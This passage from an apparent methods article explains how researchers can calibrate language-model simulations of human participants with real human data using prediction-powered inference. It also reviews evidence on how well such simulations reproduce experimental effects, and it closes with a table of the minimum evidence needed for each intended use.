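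Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and co-authors in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. When these labels replaced human ones in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time. The bias has to be a little over twice the standard error for coverage to fall that far.

### Correcting an average with real people

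Calibration starts from the fact that the average human answer equals the average prediction plus the average error of the predictions. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $f$ is the model's prediction for that person, then

$$E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y - f]$$

The researcher can estimate $E[f]$ from a large number of predictions, which are cheap, and the error from a smaller number of people.

Suppose that 200 people share $4.10 on average. The model, given a description of each of these people, predicts an average of $4.90. For 5,000 other people from the same population, whom it knows only by their descriptions, it predicts $4.80. The model was 80 cents too high for the people who played, so the researcher takes 80 cents off its prediction for the others:

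$$4.80 + (4.10 - 4.90) = 4.00$$

The result is lower than the human average of $4.10 because the model predicted that the 200 people would share 10 cents more, on average, than the 5,000. If that prediction is correct, the 200 happened to be slightly more generous than the population.

How far to trust the model about those 10 cents depends on how good its predictions are. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this kind of correction in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight $\lambda$ to it:

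$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

$\bar Y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average answer and the average prediction for the $n$ people who took part, and $\bar f_N$ is the average prediction for the $N$ others. In the example, the estimate is $4.10 - 0.10\lambda$. The researcher ignores the model at $\lambda = 0$ and applies the full correction at $\lambda = 1$.

Any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate, however biased the model is, because the two averages of its predictions have the same expected value. If the model predicted $2 too much for everyone, both averages would rise by $2 and the estimate would stay the same.

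### How many people the predictions are worth

The best $\lambda$ is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions, and $r$ the correlation between them. The averages $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ come from the same people, so they tend to be too high or too low together, which reduces the variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \frac{N+n}{N}\,\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right)$$

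This is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = r\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_f}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$$

and substituting that value gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

The first factor is the variance of the human average alone. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, predictions reduce the number of people a study needs by a fraction of about $r^2$ (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*). A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces it by about 25%, and a correlation of 0.3 by about 9%.

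In the sharing game, if $r$ is 0.5 and both standard deviations are $2, the best $\lambda$ is 0.48 and the estimate is $4.05. Its standard error is 12.3 cents, compared with 14.1 cents for the 200 people alone.

The effective sample size is the number of people needed to get the same precision without a model. The table shows it for 200 people and 5,000 further predictions, assuming predictions vary as much as answers do.

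| Correlation $r$ | Best $\lambda$ | Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 122 |
| 0.3 | 219 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 263 | 192 |
| 0.7 | 378 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 904 | 833 |

At a correlation of 0.2, about what the digital twins achieved, full correction is equivalent to losing 78 of the 200 people, because predictions that poor add more noise than information unless $\lambda$ is small. Generating more predictions hardly helps. With $r = 0.5$ and unlimited predictions, the 200 people would be equivalent to 267, only four more than with 5,000 predictions.

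The gains researchers have found are near the top of this table. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) combined human and predicted answers to moral dilemmas. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. In the formula for an average, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and even an infinite number of predictions would have raised the equivalent number of human decisions only to about 11,400.

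Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested calibration on three survey questions, about food eaten in the past day, living standards and the Supreme Court. They generated answers in four ways, two of which involved fine-tuning, and calibrated them with 100 human responses.

| | Average error | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
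| Simulated answers alone | 35% to 86% | not applicable |
| Full correction | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Best $\lambda$ | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

The largest gain on any single question was 14%. Calibration clearly removed the large errors, but mostly because of the data from the 100 people. The best $\lambda$ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the calibrated estimate was close to the plain human average.

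### What the model has to know about each person

The correlation $r$ measures whether the model's simulated results vary between people or situations in the same way as the real results. In many psychology experiments, everyone reads the same instructions and faces the same task. A model that gets only those instructions simulates everyone with the same policy, so its simulated results differ only by chance and $r$ is zero. Calibration then has no benefit, even if the model's average is exactly right.

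This is how researchers have usually run Centaur by itself. To benefit from calibration, they would have to give the model information that distinguishes the cases, such as a person's choices in a related task or the details of each moral dilemma. They would also need this information for the 5,000 people who don't take part. Survey researchers can get age, income and education from a census, but there is no comparable source for how people play slot machines.

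The predictions for both groups also have to come from the same procedure. Suppose a researcher has Centaur predict the 200 participants' choices from their real earlier choices, but simulates whole sessions for the 5,000 others. The difference in procedure alone could make the two averages differ, and the correction would then add its own bias. To avoid this, the researcher should simulate whole sessions for the 200 participants too.

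### Keeping the human sample out of fine-tuning

Researchers should calibrate a model with answers that were not used to fine-tune it. In the sharing game, suppose the researcher fine-tunes the model on the 200 people's answers until it reproduces them exactly. The model then predicts $4.10 for those people, so the measured error is zero. If it still predicts $4.80 for everyone else, the correction leaves the estimate at $4.80 and removes none of the bias.

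This requirement is weaker than the ban on training leakage. The model's training data may include descriptions of the sharing game and other people's choices in it, but not data from the people whose answers are used to measure the model's errors.

A lab with a limited budget therefore has to divide its human data between fine-tuning and calibration. Krsteski and colleagues tried different divisions of 1,000 responses to the food question, and the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for calibration. Using more for fine-tuning tended to give a more precise estimate, but with a larger and less predictable error. The best division will differ in other studies, but the result goes against the common practice of fine-tuning on all the data.

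*No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a milder version of the same problem, which arises when researchers choose $\lambda$ and estimate the variance from the same sample. In the simplest case, the estimated variance is always lower than that of the human average, even if the predictions are useless, because any two lists of numbers correlate a little by chance. With 20 people and useless predictions, the apparent reduction averages about 5%. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, in which the researcher chooses $\lambda$ on one half of the sample, applies it to the other half, and swaps the halves.

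### Treatment effects and groups

Most experiments measure a difference between conditions. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend calibration to randomised experiments. In the simplest version, the researcher calibrates the average in each condition separately and subtracts one from the other. A model that predicts which people are generally more generous makes both averages more precise, even if it cannot predict the treatment's effect at all.

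That is not true when each person completes both conditions. The comparison then removes stable differences between people, so the relevant $r$ is the correlation between people's actual and predicted changes, as Chen and colleagues show. A model can predict how much each person shares and still fail to predict whose sharing will increase under the new instructions. In that case, calibration would add nothing to a within-person study.

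Van Loon and Kanopka also provide software for planning such studies. Their guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), gives an example in which a researcher has $5,000, each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The program recommends 970 people and two predictions for each of 7,500 others, which puts 97% of the money towards people. The expected standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 people and no model. The example uses invented data in which predictions correlate with answers at about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. These correlations are much higher than those in the studies above, so researchers should expect a smaller gain in a real study.

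Correcting a model's overall average does not necessarily reduce the error for every group. Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to a fine-tuned model's answers about food. The error fell for six of the seven groups they list, including from 14% to 9% for men, but rose from 5% to 7% for women. A researcher who wants to compare men and women needs data from enough people in each group to calibrate the two separately.

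Any faults in the human sample also carry over to the calibrated estimate. If the 200 people are online volunteers, the corrected estimate describes online volunteers. Hullman and colleagues mention newer methods that reweight the sample towards the target population, but these depend on further assumptions about how the volunteers differ from everyone else.

### Replicating published experiments in simulation

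Many researchers skip calibration and point to how often language models reproduce published results. The largest such comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite is by Cui and co-authors, who simulated 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management. Hoq and Weninger (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that, depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects were significant and in the same direction as in people. For interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, the range was 46% to 63%. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the rate for main effects dropped from 77% to 42%.

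Up to 83% of the results that were not significant in the human studies also became significant when the same models simulated them. This makes the 81% much less impressive. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for experiments, of which 10 would work with people, and a model gives a significant result for 81% of those 10 and 83% of the other 90. The model would flag about 83 ideas, of which 8 would work, and this is about the same 10% success rate as picking ideas at random.

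The situation is probably somewhat better than that, because the two percentages are maximums and may belong to different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. But a researcher will still learn very little from whether a simulated effect is significant.

The size of a simulated effect is more informative. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments that measured 469 effects in 119,330 Americans. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects, and it did about as well as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that appeared after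 GPT-4's training text was collected, so memorised results can't explain it. In 15 very large studies that compared many treatments, the correlation was lower, but still similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects. This does little harm when a researcher only wants to know which treatment will work best, but it can lead a researcher who is planning a sample size to recruit too few people. If the true difference between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations but the simulation predicts 0.4, the researcher would recruit 98 people per group, expecting an 80% chance of a significant result. The real chance would be 29%, and reaching 80% would take 392 people per group.

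Some models exaggerate effects much more than others. Hoq and Weninger ran the same analysis on 522 people and on simulated versions of them. Both groups rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. The labels changed the ratings of the people and of all three models. They accounted for 0.3% of the variance in people, 0.2% in GPT-5.2, 0.1% in Google's Gemma 2 and 16.8% in a small Llama model, so a researcher who had used only the Llama model would have greatly overestimated the effect.

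Larger models also did better at reproducing the results of nine laboratory experiments from operations management, which studies decisions such as how much stock to order. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced three of the nine hypothesis tests and the 72-billion-parameter model reproduced seven. The paper attributes such successes to instruction tuning, but all 11 models it tested were instruction-tuned, so it has no comparison to support this. Binz and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models slightly worse at predicting people's next choices.

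All these studies used general-purpose models. The fine-tuned models of Kolluri and colleagues came closer to the human distribution of answers, but that doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes simulated treatment effects more accurate.

### Screening ideas on a model first

Hullman and colleagues see simulate-then-validate as less risky because the final test is on people. An effect that exists only in the model wastes time and money but does not enter the literature as a finding about people. They doubt that the approach will save as much effort as its supporters hope, because most effects in social science are small and models are least reliable on small effects. In four simulated social situations, Manning and co-authors' model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

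If researchers test only the model's promising ideas on people, they will miss any real effects that the model fails to predict. For example, people are well known to explore more in long bandit games than in short ones, but Centaur did not when Namazova and colleagues ran it by itself. A researcher who had screened designs with Centaur would probably have dropped that one. Researchers can find out how often this happens only by running some of the rejected designs with people too. Hullman and colleagues suggest that when labs publish their final human results, they also report how they used simulations, so that others can judge how far to trust a model's ranking.

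### Testing models on well-established effects

Matching a published experiment means little if the experiment's result was a fluke. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 12 studies containing 45 hypotheses that later human research had supported. One is the framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when the choice is about gains and a risky one when it is about losses. The paper tests ten models, each with four ways of describing the simulated participants, from no description to a full life story.

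Their measure of agreement compares the evidence from people and from the simulation. If $\pi_h$ is the probability that an effect exists given the human data, and $\pi_a$ the same probability given the simulated data, the score is

$$\pi_h\pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

When both probabilities are 0.95, the score is 0.905. When the simulated data are uninformative and $\pi_a$ is 0.5, the score is 0.5 whatever people did. A version for directional hypotheses also counts strong effects in opposite directions as disagreement.

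Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues describe the scores for individual tests as polarised, so the averages mix clear successes with clear failures. A second score, which compares the sizes of the effects on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match), ranged from about 0 to 0.29.

The second score may be too harsh because it compares a model's results with those of the original studies, which often found larger effects than later research did. The original framing study found an effect of 1.05, while a later meta-analysis estimated it at 0.31 (the measures differ slightly, but both are roughly in standard deviations). A model that reproduced the later, probably more accurate figure would lose points.

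No single way of describing the participants was best for every kind of task. Giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash a life story for each participant raised its agreement on judgement and bias from 0.50 to 0.67, but lowered it on economic games from 0.51 to 0.20. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of generating simulated survey respondents and also found that they differed widely in how well they matched people. With so many options, a researcher can nearly always find one that gives the desired result. The safest course is to settle on the model, prompt and sampling method before seeing any results, or to choose them on one set of human data and test them on another.

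### Samples that agree with themselves

Repeating a simulation shows only whether its results are stable. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They surveyed three samples of people and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

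| Sample | Share of consistency checks passed between waves |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, all respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, varied personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best synthetic samples were almost as consistent as people, but their average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. The more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. A second simulated study that confirms the first therefore cannot replace a human replication, because the same model will usually repeat its mistakes.

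### The minimum evidence for each use

| Intended use | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Finding faults in the instructions or the analysis code | Complete simulated sessions that a researcher has read through. They support no conclusion about people. |
| Deciding which designs to run first | Simulated effects that rank similar past experiments in roughly the human order, then human tests of the chosen designs and a few rejected ones |
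| Choosing a sample size | Effect sizes from people, or simulated ones scaled down by the exaggeration found in similar experiments |
| Predicting the next choice in a familiar experiment | A better NLL on held-out participants than a good cognitive model and a repetition rule achieve |
| Studying how people learn or explore during a session | Free-running sessions that reproduce the relevant effects, including under a condition absent from training |
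| Estimating an average in a population | A random sample of that population, kept out of fine-tuning, with the calibrated estimate reported beside the human-only one |
| Estimating a treatment effect | People randomly assigned to the conditions, and calibration that covers every condition |
| Comparing groups of people | Enough people in each group to calibrate it separately, and a check on the spread within groups |
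| Replacing people within a defined set of scenarios | Human answers to a random sample of the set, not used to choose the model or prompt, that show errors too small to change the conclusion |
| Replacing people in an entirely new experiment | No leakage, and errors that leave the estimate unchanged, which only human data from that experiment can show |
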